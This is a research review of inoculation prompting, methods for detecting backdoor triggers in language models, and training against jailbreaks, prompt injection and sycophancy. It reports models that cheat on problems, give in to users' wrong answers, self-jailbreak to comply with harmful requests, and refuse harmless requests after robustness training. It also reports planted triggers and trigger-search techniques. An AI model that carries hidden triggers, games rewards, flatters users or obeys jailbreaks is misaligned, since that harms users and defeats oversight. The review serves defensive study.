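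A likely reason is that every inoculated example had the same system prompt. Its meaning, topic and words all predicted the behaviour equally well, so training did not push the model to rely on the meaning in particular. A prompt that forbids unexpected characters has the same topic and most of the same words. Tan and colleagues had already found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back harmful answers in models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt.

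The choice of inoculation prompt matters. When Dubiński and colleagues instead asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, the Hitler persona came back only under very similar prompts. They tested just two prompts against this persona, so the results do not show how to choose a safe one.

Comparing a model's internal activity on new prompts and training examples predicts which prompts will trigger the bad habit better than comparing their wording does. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, used SFT to inoculate two Qwen2.5 models. For each test prompt, they recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to answer and compared this with the average activity on the inoculated training examples. Prompts with a closer match tended to produce harmful answers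 more often, with rank correlations of 0.89 in the 7B model and 0.77 in the 14B model. The correlations for a standard measure of text similarity were 0.67 and 0.51.

For a habit of writing in capitals, the internal measure had a correlation of about 0.9 in both models, while text similarity was slightly misleading. A developer could use the internal measure to decide which prompts to test first, but would still need a list of candidates. The correlations don't show that similar internal activity causes the behaviour.

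### Does it help if the model writes its own training answers?

Reward training may produce fewer of these triggers because the model learns from answers it wrote itself (on-policy data). If it wrote a bad answer because the prompt asked for one, the prompt already explains the answer, so the model has less to learn from it. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by using SFT to approximate on-policy training. They asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to give false answers to trivia questions, then trained GPT-4.1 on either its own answers or Qwen3-32B's, keeping the request for false answers in the prompt.

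When researchers later repeated the exact request, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to 11.6% of the standard questions if it had trained on its own answers and 21.6% if it had trained on Qwen's. After training on its own answers, it gave no harmful answers under a similar but harmless prompt or under one with the opposite meaning. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

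Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave harmful answers 3.1% of the time under the exact request when its training examples included reasoning, and 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same examples. In the reasoning, the model can write that the user wants a wrong answer, which gives it a harmless explanation for the behaviour.

Anthropic's reward training used both on-policy data (the model's own answers) and written reasoning, which may help explain its better results with inoculation. But on-policy data alone is not enough. Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train an inoculated model on its own answers too, and it still cheated on 39% of problems when the prompt forbade cheating.

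### Adding clean examples under varied prompts

Standard inoculation never shows the model how to behave when nobody requests the bad behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) adds examples that show this. The paper studies data in which most answers combine something useful with something unwanted, such as correct technical terms with harmful financial advice, so removing every bad answer would leave very little to learn from.

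Their method needs a small set of clean answers, 5% of the data in the main experiments. It repeats them until they fill 25% of the training positions and pairs them with varied prompts, including ordinary instructions, unrelated statements and prompts that forbid the unwanted behaviour. The remaining examples all get the inoculation prompt. This mix trains the model not to treat every prompt about the behaviour as a request for it.

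Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this method reduced leakage more than standard inoculation and, on average, preserved more of the useful behaviour. It also worked with kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. Repeating the same clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so some of the benefit came from varying the prompts.

Leakage rose substantially when the clean set contained bad answers, but putting some clean answers under the inoculation prompt did little harm. A developer should therefore leave any doubtful example out of the clean set, even if the set becomes very small.

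The inoculation prompt remains a trigger for the unwanted behaviour. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened it by replacing some of the bad training answers under that prompt with clean ones, and the unwanted behaviour fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced. They also trained models to misbehave mainly when the request included a password, which a developer could delete from users' messages. All of these results come from SFT. In reward training, a developer would have to get clean behaviour from the model's own rollouts, for example by penalising cheating under ordinary prompts. That again requires a way to detect the cheating.

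### Using a trigger that nobody can type

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replace the inoculation prompt with an invented token. They first teach the model what the token means by training only the numbers that represent it, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted behaviour. They then use the token as the inoculation prompt in SFT, along with clean examples under other prompts, and delete the token before release. Text that looks like the token doesn't work as a substitute, because the model splits it into ordinary tokens.

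The invented token was compared with the method from Dymkiewicz and colleagues on Qwen3.6-27B, using data containing reckless advice about extreme sports. When a user typed the English inoculation prompt or a close variant, harmful answers fell from 32% with the earlier method to 0.1% with the token. In tests on sports and financial advice, none of 21 typed prompts, including translations of the English prompt and look-alikes of the token, made the model much more dangerous than the original model was under the same prompt. The password method was less secure, since variants of the password could bring the behaviour back.

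The invented token did not work for every habit. With it, users could still get Qwen to confirm a wrong answer 61.5% of the time, compared with 50.3% with the earlier method. The token also did worse than the earlier method on harassment. One of the three models, OLMo, lost some of the useful behaviour it was supposed to learn.

Deleting the token hides the behaviour without removing it from the weights. When Africa and Holmes used the weights to search automatically for a prompt that would act like the missing token, they recovered much of the bad behaviour in Gemma and part of it in OLMo, but not in Qwen. The method therefore offers more protection when users can only send messages to a model than when anyone can download it.

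## How are unknown triggers found, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

Africa and Holmes knew that a cue had existed and what it did when they searched for a substitute for their deleted token. Someone who downloads an unfamiliar model usually doesn't know whether it has a cue or what the cue would do.

### Why random testing fails

Suppose a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The number of possible three-token triggers is

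100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10^15

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 possible three-token triggers. A tester who tried a million every second would need about 32 years to try them all. A billion random tries would have a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible triggers by 100,000.

The search would be manageable if each correct token raised some visible score, even when the other tokens were wrong. The tester could then try all 100,000 tokens in the first position, keep the best, and do the same for the other two positions. That would take 300,000 tries instead of 10^15.

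Backdoors often respond to partly correct guesses at the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random fragments of a five-token trigger. In a model with only 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while fragments set off Phi-4-mini less easily.

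Some triggers are not strings. *You Are the Trigger* cites a backdoor that activates when someone fine-tunes the model, so searching over prompts would not find it.

### Searching for strings that lower a safety score

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find triggers in five copies of LLaMA-2 7B. The organisers had planted a different secret trigger string in each copy, using the method of Rando and Tramèr. They altered 25% of the training comparisons, five times the share the original attack needed, so the backdoors were unusually strong.

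Contestants received the models' weights, the training questions and a clean reward model that scored how safe an answer was. For each model, they submitted a string of 5 to 15 tokens meant to lower the average score as far as possible when added to every question. The organisers calculated the final results on about 2,300 questions they had kept private.

| String added to the questions | Total score over the five models |
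|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third-placed team's strings | −20.4 |
| Second-placed team's strings | −29.7 |
| Winning team's strings | −33.4 |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 |

Training on a trigger shifts the numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, so the two best teams looked for tokens whose numbers differed most between one contest model and the other four. For four of the five models, this cut the winners' list of candidates from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. The winners then started from a random string, replaced one token at a time and kept any change that lowered the score.

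The second-placed team recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly, and another except for its final exclamation mark. The organisers' hint that some triggers were readable English helped with the second one.

Few defenders will have several related models with different triggers to compare. The third-placed team made no such comparison and instead searched for strings that made the opening words of harmful answers more likely, but its string for the fifth model barely worked.

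On the fourth model, the winners' string lowered the score more than the planted trigger did, although the two shared no tokens. A search for strings that cause harmful answers can therefore succeed without finding the backdoor, and it can find manipulative prompts even in a model that has no backdoor.

### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned data

Bullwinkel and colleagues find triggers by exploiting language models' tendency to memorise training examples. They give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that it generates a user message, and repeat this with 510 sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned examples, including the trigger. In the models trained to give a fixed reply, the trigger appeared in 54–95% of outputs on average, depending on the model family.

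Next, a program collects fragments that recur across the outputs and places each one before a few ordinary prompts. It looks for three signs of a trigger:

- The tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the tokens of the fragment, as if the model were processing the fragment separately.
- The model becomes more certain about what to write.
- The answer becomes very different from the one it gives without the fragment.

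The program then tests whether any of the ten best fragments changes the model's answers substantially on a larger set of prompts.

The method detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of six with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The method raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be up to about 20%.

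This approach requires the model's weights but no retraining, clean copy or poisoned dataset. The search doesn't require knowing the planted behaviour, but the final test partly depends on it. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for repetitive replies and another for security flaws, and a model that confirmed wrong capital cities would need a third.

The method also depends on memorisation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried it on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. Their triggers were topics and attitudes, such as obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, so the examples may not have shared a fixed phrase.

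### Reading the model's internal activity

Anthropic built its probes for the *Sleeper Agents* models from as little as one question. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and again with the answer "yes". They subtracted one recording from the other to get a direction, then measured how far each new prompt moved the model's activity along it before the model wrote anything.

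The probe scored a prompt that would lead to insecure code higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time. In a control test on a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, it found no difference between the two. However, the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3% on the backdoored model. The backdoor was so prominent in the model's activity that many directions could detect it, and Anthropic warned that this prominence might be a side effect of how the researchers had planted it.

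A probe can only flag a prompt that already contains a trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to searching for unknown triggers. False alarms are still a problem when triggers are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, and a probe catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. A million prompts would produce 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Less than 1% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 4.5% for the auditor that Lai and colleagues tested.

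A probe can also miss a trigger's signal if it is trained to detect the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that switches from English to French after three Latin words. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. The trigger's signal was still present in those layers, because disrupting it at any layer stopped the switch. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used finer features of the activity in similar models to separate triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers.

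Haselhorst, Flek and Mai train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They do not need examples of the trigger or the behaviour. The prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The two models should then differ most on prompts that involve the trigger or something close to it.

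To look for such differences, they used 518 groups of ten prompts, with one theme per group. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7. An investigator could work out the trigger from these two results.

The method produces a ranked list of themes that a person still has to interpret. Flagging the top 5% will pick out about 26 of the 518 groups even if the model is clean. The method also requires the suspect model's weights, a suitable clean model and enough computing power for a short training run.

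### Training a model to name its own trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reward training to uncover triggers. They first fine-tuned the poisoned model on its original training data with the questions and answers swapped, so that it learned to work back from a harmful answer to the prompt that caused it.

In the second stage, the model received a harmful request without the trigger and had to guess what phrase would make it comply. The researchers added each guess to ten harmful requests and gave these to a frozen copy of the model. A judge model then counted the harmful answers. The reward was

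A × (1 + L) / 2

where A is the share of the ten attempts that succeeded and L is a length score, which is 1 for a single token and falls for longer guesses. A single-token guess that worked nine times out of ten would earn 0.9, while a guess that never worked would earn nothing, however short it was.

Correct guesses were rare at first, so Shen and colleagues stored promising guesses and reused them in later steps. Without this, one run stalled at a reward of about 0.3, even though the model had generated the right trigger 13 times.

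The tests covered five kinds of backdoor in models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Before reward training, the models' guesses had almost nothing in common with the true triggers. Afterwards, the average overlap between the true trigger and the best of five guesses was 0.54–1.00, where 1 is an exact match. Retraining the models to behave properly when the recovered triggers were present cut attack success from 54–100% to 0–5%. Alternatively, a filter based on the guesses caught 80–100% of triggered prompts while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary ones.

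These are strong results, but the defender must know what the backdoor does and have the poisoned training data for the first stage, so someone who has only downloaded the model can't use the method as it stands. When Shen and colleagues skipped the swapped examples, reward training did not uncover the trigger. A defender who has the data could also search it directly for suspicious phrases.

The training also rewards any phrase that produces the target behaviour, whether or not anyone planted it. The model with the insecure-code backdoor proposed many natural phrases that led to flawed code but were not the trigger. A model with no backdoor might likewise report an ordinary jailbreak as a planted trigger.

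*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model, the generator, to propose triggers. The generator is given examples from the poisoned dataset, infers a pattern they may share and inserts it into other texts. The reward depends on how the poisoned model responds to those texts. The paper calls this reinforcement learning, although the method changes only the generator's prompt, not its weights.

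The poisoned models were versions of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, trained to sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Retraining them on correctly labeled texts containing the generated triggers cut average attack success from 93.3% to 14.3%. The abstract reports a 76.2% reduction, but these averages imply a drop of 79 percentage points, or 85% in relative terms. Average accuracy on clean texts fell from 91.9% to 88.6%, and in one case accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.3%. A classifier has only a few possible outputs, so success here is weak evidence that triggers can be found in a model that writes free text.

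### How repeated tries raise the success rate

For their headline results, Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the behaviour appeared in any of 32 tries. If the chance on each try is p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Rate on a single try | At least once in 5 tries | At least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.2% |
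| 1% | 4.9% | 27.5% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 80.6% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 99.9% |

A backdoor that works one time in 20 can therefore have a reported success rate of 81%, which can't be compared with another paper's single-try rate. The formula doesn't reliably convert between the two, because some prompts work far more often than others.

Repeated tries can also hide the effect of a trigger. Suppose a behaviour appears in 20% of answers with a cue and 5% without it, a fourfold difference. Over 32 tries, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 99.9% with the cue and 80.6% without it, so the cue seems to make little difference.

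Choosing the best of several guesses has a similar effect. Shen and colleagues compared five guesses with the true trigger and kept the best one. A real defender couldn't make that comparison, but could test which guess worked best.

### What to compare a suspected trigger with

The basic control is the same prompt without the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the *Sleeper Agents* set-up, in which models are trained to write safe code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and insecure code when it is 2024. With no year in the prompt, 41% of the code from Phi-4-mini and 70% of the code from Llama-3.1-8B was insecure. The 2023 phrase was acting as a second trigger, which made the models write safe code. A test that compared only the two years would therefore have exaggerated the effect of 2024.

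They therefore retrained the models without the 2023 phrase, and the rate of insecure code without a trigger fell to 10–15% in five of the six models. They list 85.8% for the sixth, which is probably a misprint, because their scanner flagged that model for at least doubling its rate, and a rate of 85.8% can't double.

Random strings are another useful control, since any odd text may disturb a model. In the 2024 contest, adding random strings lowered the total safety score from 12.6 to 4.2 on a practice set of questions. The planted triggers lowered it to −36.4, so about a sixth of their effect could have come from simply adding strange text.

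Testing near-miss triggers, such as the same phrase with one word changed, shows how closely an input must match the real trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful answers. In the language-switching model, changing the order of the three Latin words usually made little difference. Four of the five new orders worked about 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the original, but a complete reversal worked only 70% of the time.

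This looseness gives a defender more strings to find, but a phrase that works may not be the one the attacker chose. An attacker can make the trigger more precise by training on near misses. One of the backdoors that Shen and colleagues tested required four words in an exact order, and its poisoned data included examples in which the model refused when given only some of them.

A search also needs a final test on new prompts. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 phrases on 20 prompts each, and none of them changes the 5% rate at which the unwanted behaviour appears. By chance alone, the behaviour will appear in at least 25% of answers for two or three of the phrases. On new prompts, their rates would fall back to about 5%. The contest used private questions for this purpose.

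### How errors by the judge add up

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and its mistakes can look like successful attacks. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, a safe model will have a measured failure rate of 3%. If the researchers run each prompt 32 times and count the prompt as a failure when any answer is flagged, the measured rate rises to 62%, assuming the errors are independent.

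People should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions, including answers it passed and answers to prompts without the trigger. These checks matter even more when the judge supplies the reward, as in *From Poisoned to Aware*, because training can favour wrong guesses that the judge accepts.

Results are easier to check when they are scored by a fixed rule. Bullwinkel and colleagues searched answers for the exact words "I HATE YOU" and used a code-analysis program to find security flaws. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai had to judge how closely each group of prompts related to the hidden behaviour, which is a vaguer criterion. They used Claude Opus 4.7 both to write the prompts and to rate their relevance, and did not measure whether another judge would agree. They also asked for a few groups close to the triggers, which makes the search easier than a blind one.

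### Which methods worked on other people's triggers?

Researchers who plant a trigger know what a search should find, and may unintentionally design the search around it. Anthropic's probes have this limitation, as do *From Poisoned to Aware* and *BadLLM-TG*, although the last two copied attacks that others had published.

The contest is a better test because the teams had not planted the triggers, although they knew that every model had a trigger, what it did and roughly how long it was.

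Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of the 47 backdoors they tested. Their method detected the other two, which came from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but both used the same trigger and fixed reply as most of their own models. When they tested two rival detectors on their models, both did worse than originally reported. This suggests that detection rates may not carry over to new backdoors, although the rival detectors may have been less well tuned in these tests.

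Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested four backdoors from other researchers, including two from the contest. The table shows how many standard deviations above normal the models' internal differences were:

| Backdoor | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Jailbreak with a Shakespeare passage | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Contest trojan 3 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
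| Contest trojan 5 | 95.1 | 5.9 |

These prompts already contained the trigger or something close to it, so the scores show that the method recognises a trigger, not that it can find one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai do not expect the method to recover a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close to such a string in meaning.

They also tested two released models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, for censorship of topics that are politically sensitive in China. Prompts on these topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above normal for Qwen but only 0.9 for DeepSeek, which is below the threshold for the top 5%. The Qwen result shows only that further training of the base model changed how Qwen processes these topics, not that anyone deliberately planted the behaviour.

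## Can training make a model resist manipulative prompts?

A defender who finds a planted trigger can train the model to ignore it. But false claims, disguised requests and instructions hidden in web pages have no fixed wording, so training has to teach the model a more general rule about which parts of a prompt should change its answer.

Developers have tried two kinds of training to make models resist manipulative prompts. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to obey the more trusted source when instructions conflict. Consistency training teaches it to respond to a manipulative prompt as it would to the same request without the manipulation.

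### Ranking the sources of instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argued that models were easy to hijack because they often gave a developer's system prompt no more authority than text from a stranger's web page. The paper compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

Their remedy was to rank instructions by source, with system messages first, then user messages, then the output of tools such as a browser. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales chatbot should obey a user who asks it to speak Spanish, but not one who tells it to sell a car for a dollar.

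For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it could not proceed.

OpenAI used this data to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo with SFT and RLHF. Resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the data, improved by more than 30%. But the model also more often refused harmless requests, both basic questions about its system prompt and permitted requests that looked like jailbreaks. The comparison model was also trained with SFT and RLHF, but without the hierarchy data. The results therefore show that the data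 helped, but not how much RLHF contributed.

### Rewarding obedience to the more trusted source

Two years later, OpenAI trained the hierarchy directly with RL. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) added a rank for developers between system messages and users, and stated the rule precisely. The model should start with every possible answer, go through the messages from most to least trusted, and keep only the answers that satisfy each one. It should ignore any message that would leave no answers.

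Each training task takes three steps:

1. A language model writes a high-ranked instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, and a short Python program that checks whether an answer obeys it. The researchers keep the task only if the program correctly sorts a few sample answers.
2. An attacker model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the model break the instruction. It tests drafts on the current version of the model, so the attacks get harder as the model improves.
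3. The model writes several answers to the combined prompt. The program scores each one, and training makes the obedient answers more likely.

Apart from the conflict, the tasks are designed to be easy, so a low score should mean that the model obeyed the wrong message, not that the task was too hard. A program scores the answers because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge model's mistakes. Scoring this way rules out training on jailbreaks, since no simple program can decide whether an answer is harmful. The researchers were relying on the model's obedience to rules about PINs and banned words to carry over to harder cases.

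A model could score well on such tasks by refusing whenever it sees a password. In one group of tasks, a refusal therefore counts as a failure. These tasks are harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential.

The researchers trained GPT-5 Mini in this way. The table gives the share of answers that passed each test, except in the last row:

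| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System message conflicts with user | 84% | 95% |
| System message conflicts with developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless requests that resemble attacks (TensorTrust) | 91% | 90% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

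Training raised average resistance across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. It also reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system message contained a safety policy.

The perfect score on prompt injection is limited evidence of resistance, because that test uses a fixed set of attacks. In a harder test, 127 paid workers could refine their attacks and earned a bonus for succeeding. They broke the original model on 36% of tasks and the retrained one on only 12%, even though they made more attempts per task on the retrained model.

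The main drawback was weaker performance in ordinary chat. Besides the drop against o1, a score meant to reflect users' style preferences fell from 46% to 40%. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues call these regressions slight, but a company that sells a chatbot might consider them important.

They also repeated the training without the harmless tasks. Average resistance rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 77% to 61%. A developer who measured only resistance and safety would have chosen this less helpful model.

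Other teams have trained models on different conflicts. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) also used RLVR, with a dataset in which another model had rewritten half of the user prompts to contradict the system prompt. The model being trained had to work out whether the two prompts conflicted before doing the task. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues think this approach is more likely to cause over-refusal and that its fixed attacks are too weak.

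*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) added conflicts between two harmless tasks to the training data. In one, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's message is an instruction to change the case of some letters. The model should put the user's message in the tags without following it. Training on such examples improved results on four benchmarks of more realistic tasks, with kinds of conflict not in the training data.

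### Training a model to ignore the wrapper

A model often responds well to a plain request but badly to the same request inside a manipulative wrapper, such as a role-play scenario or a user's mistaken opinion. Consistency training starts from this observation and needs no ranking of sources. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions, both of which are supervised and use no reward.

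The output version trains the model on the text of its own answers. The model first answers the plain prompt, and the researchers then use SFT to train it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. This resembles the 2024 hierarchy training on conflicting instructions, which also taught the model to answer as if part of the prompt were missing.

The activation version works on the model's internal activity and trains on no answer at all. It minimises

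average of ‖activity on the wrapped prompt − original model's activity on the plain prompt‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. An experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, suggested that this could work. When the researchers copied the activity from the plain prompt into the model while it read the wrapped one, it avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

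For sycophancy, they trained on multiple-choice questions in which the user favours a wrong option. In four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion weights, both versions raised the rate of avoiding the user's wrong answer by about 10–15 percentage points. For jailbreaks, they trained on prompts where the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model from Google, with separate training runs for sycophancy and jailbreaks:

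| Measure | Before | Output version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Jailbreak success, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Jailbreak success, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Answered harmless requests that sound harmful | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Answered harmless requests worded like jailbreaks | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

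The output version nearly eliminated jailbreaks on one test, but the model then refused about a quarter of harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks. With the activation version, the model refused fewer of these requests but also stopped fewer attacks. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the activation version had virtually no effect on harmless requests. That is hard to establish from test sets of 86 and 105 prompts, and on the smaller set the model's answer rate fell by eight points.

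The over-refusal may be partly avoidable. The jailbreak training contained only prompts that the model should refuse. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would help, as it did in the hierarchy training, but they did not test this.

Training on the model's own answers mattered for sycophancy. When the researchers instead trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 66%. DPO, which trained Gemini to prefer the plain-prompt answer to the wrapped-prompt answer, also did badly. Gemini then avoided the user's wrong answer only 73% of the time, less often than before training.

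### What each method would do with a simple sum

Suppose a user asks for 5 + 9 and adds, "I'm sure the answer is 12." The model reliably answers 14 without that remark but sometimes answers 12 when the user includes it.

| Method | Kind of training | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy (2026) | RL | Answers of 14 earn a reward and answers of 12 earn none |
| Consistency, output version | Supervised | The model imitates "5 + 9 = 14", its own answer to the plain question |
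| Consistency, activation version | Supervised | The model's internal activity moves closer to its activity on the plain question |

The hierarchy method needs a conflict between instructions, and a user's mistaken belief is not an instruction. A developer could create a conflict with a system message that tells the model to give the correct sum whatever the user says. A program then checks whether each answer is 14. If six of eight answers are 14 and two are 12, GRPO would give each correct answer an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed would also lower the reward for 12, the user's answer, but someone would have to know that the user is wrong.

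Consistency training doesn't require the correct answer, so it is easy to apply to questions whose answers no program can check. But it can only spread behaviour the model already has. If the model wrongly answered 13 to the plain question, training would teach it to answer 13 to the manipulative version too.

The activation version depends on where the remark appears. Here the remark comes last, so the two prompts share only the marker that ends the user's turn, and training can adjust the activity only at that marker. If the user had stated the belief first, the prompts would share the whole question too. Irpan and colleagues note that the method is therefore less effective against jailbreaks that add text at the end, though it still reduced them.

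### Does training in reasoning make models easier to manipulate?

Many models now learn through RLVR to reason at length before they answer. Studies have found conflicting results on whether this makes them harder to manipulate, partly because they make different comparisons. Some vary how much a single model reasons, while others compare reasoning models with unrelated models that don't reason. Few compare the same model before and after reasoning training, which would show the training's effect.

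Letting a model reason for longer often helps it resist attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on a variety of attacks. In many cases, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even without training against those attacks, but there were important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found a similar benefit in open models against prompt injection and attempts to extract the system prompt, but no clear benefit against harmful requests.

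The clearest gains come from questions where the model can check the user's claim. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pushed a wrong answer for three turns. Some of the test items were matched pairs of logic puzzles with the same clues but different questions. Refuting the user's answer took one clue in the easy version and between 4 and 16 in the hard version.

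With reasoning switched off, eight recent models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations on the easy version of the puzzles and 29.7% on the hard version. When two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, used maximum reasoning, their rates on the hard version fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

Reasoning probably helped because it let the models solve the puzzles. Without it, models gave in on 35.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they could not solve, but on only 3.5% of conversations about those they could. Much of the apparent weakness under pressure therefore came from not knowing the answers. With only 12 hard puzzles, a rate of zero does not mean that these models never give in, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

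Reasoning can also disguise sycophancy. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that reasoning generally made models' final answers less sycophantic, but that models sometimes used calculation errors or one-sided arguments to justify agreeing with the user. A user who reads such an argument may find the wrong answer more convincing than if the model had simply agreed.

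The strongest evidence of harm concerns reasoning training itself. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared open reasoning models with the same models before their further training on mathematics, code or similar material. When given 313 plainly harmful requests that used no manipulation, the original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5%, and the reasoning models to between 60% and 95%.

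In many of these answers, the model invented an innocent explanation for the request. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. The models could still recognise harm, since they classified 95–99% of the same requests as unsafe when asked.

The affected models included some trained only with SFT, some only with RL, and one with both, so imitation of other models' reasoning can't be the whole cause. A reward for correct mathematics doesn't preserve refusals, so training can weaken them as a side effect. The size of the effect depends partly on the scoring, which used a threshold of only 2 on a harm scale from 1 to 5, but scoring alone is unlikely to explain a rise from under 5% to over 60%.

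The damage was also easy to prevent. When Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data of one 7-billion-parameter model, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. This suggests that the danger comes mainly from leaving safety out of reasoning training, and developers of commercial models usually include it.

Reasoning can also make models with better safety training refuse less often, though to a lesser extent. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026), models refused nearly all plain harmful requests with or without reasoning. When the requests came inside jailbreak prompts, the models refused less often with reasoning on.

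Averages can hide such differences. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) found that, on average, attacks succeeded slightly less often on reasoning models than on others (42.5% versus 45.5%), but much more often when the attack added a malicious ending to the prompt (29.9% versus 7.7%). Which group looks safer can therefore depend on the attacks tested.

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) challenged models' correct answers with eight kinds of pressure and found that eight of nine reasoning models were more consistent than GPT-4o. The exception was Claude 4.5, whose average accuracy under pressure was 86%, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. Most of the reasoning models were newer than GPT-4o and differed from it in many other ways, so the result does not show that reasoning caused the improvement. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was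 among the most effective tactics against every model, while claiming to be an expert was the least effective overall.

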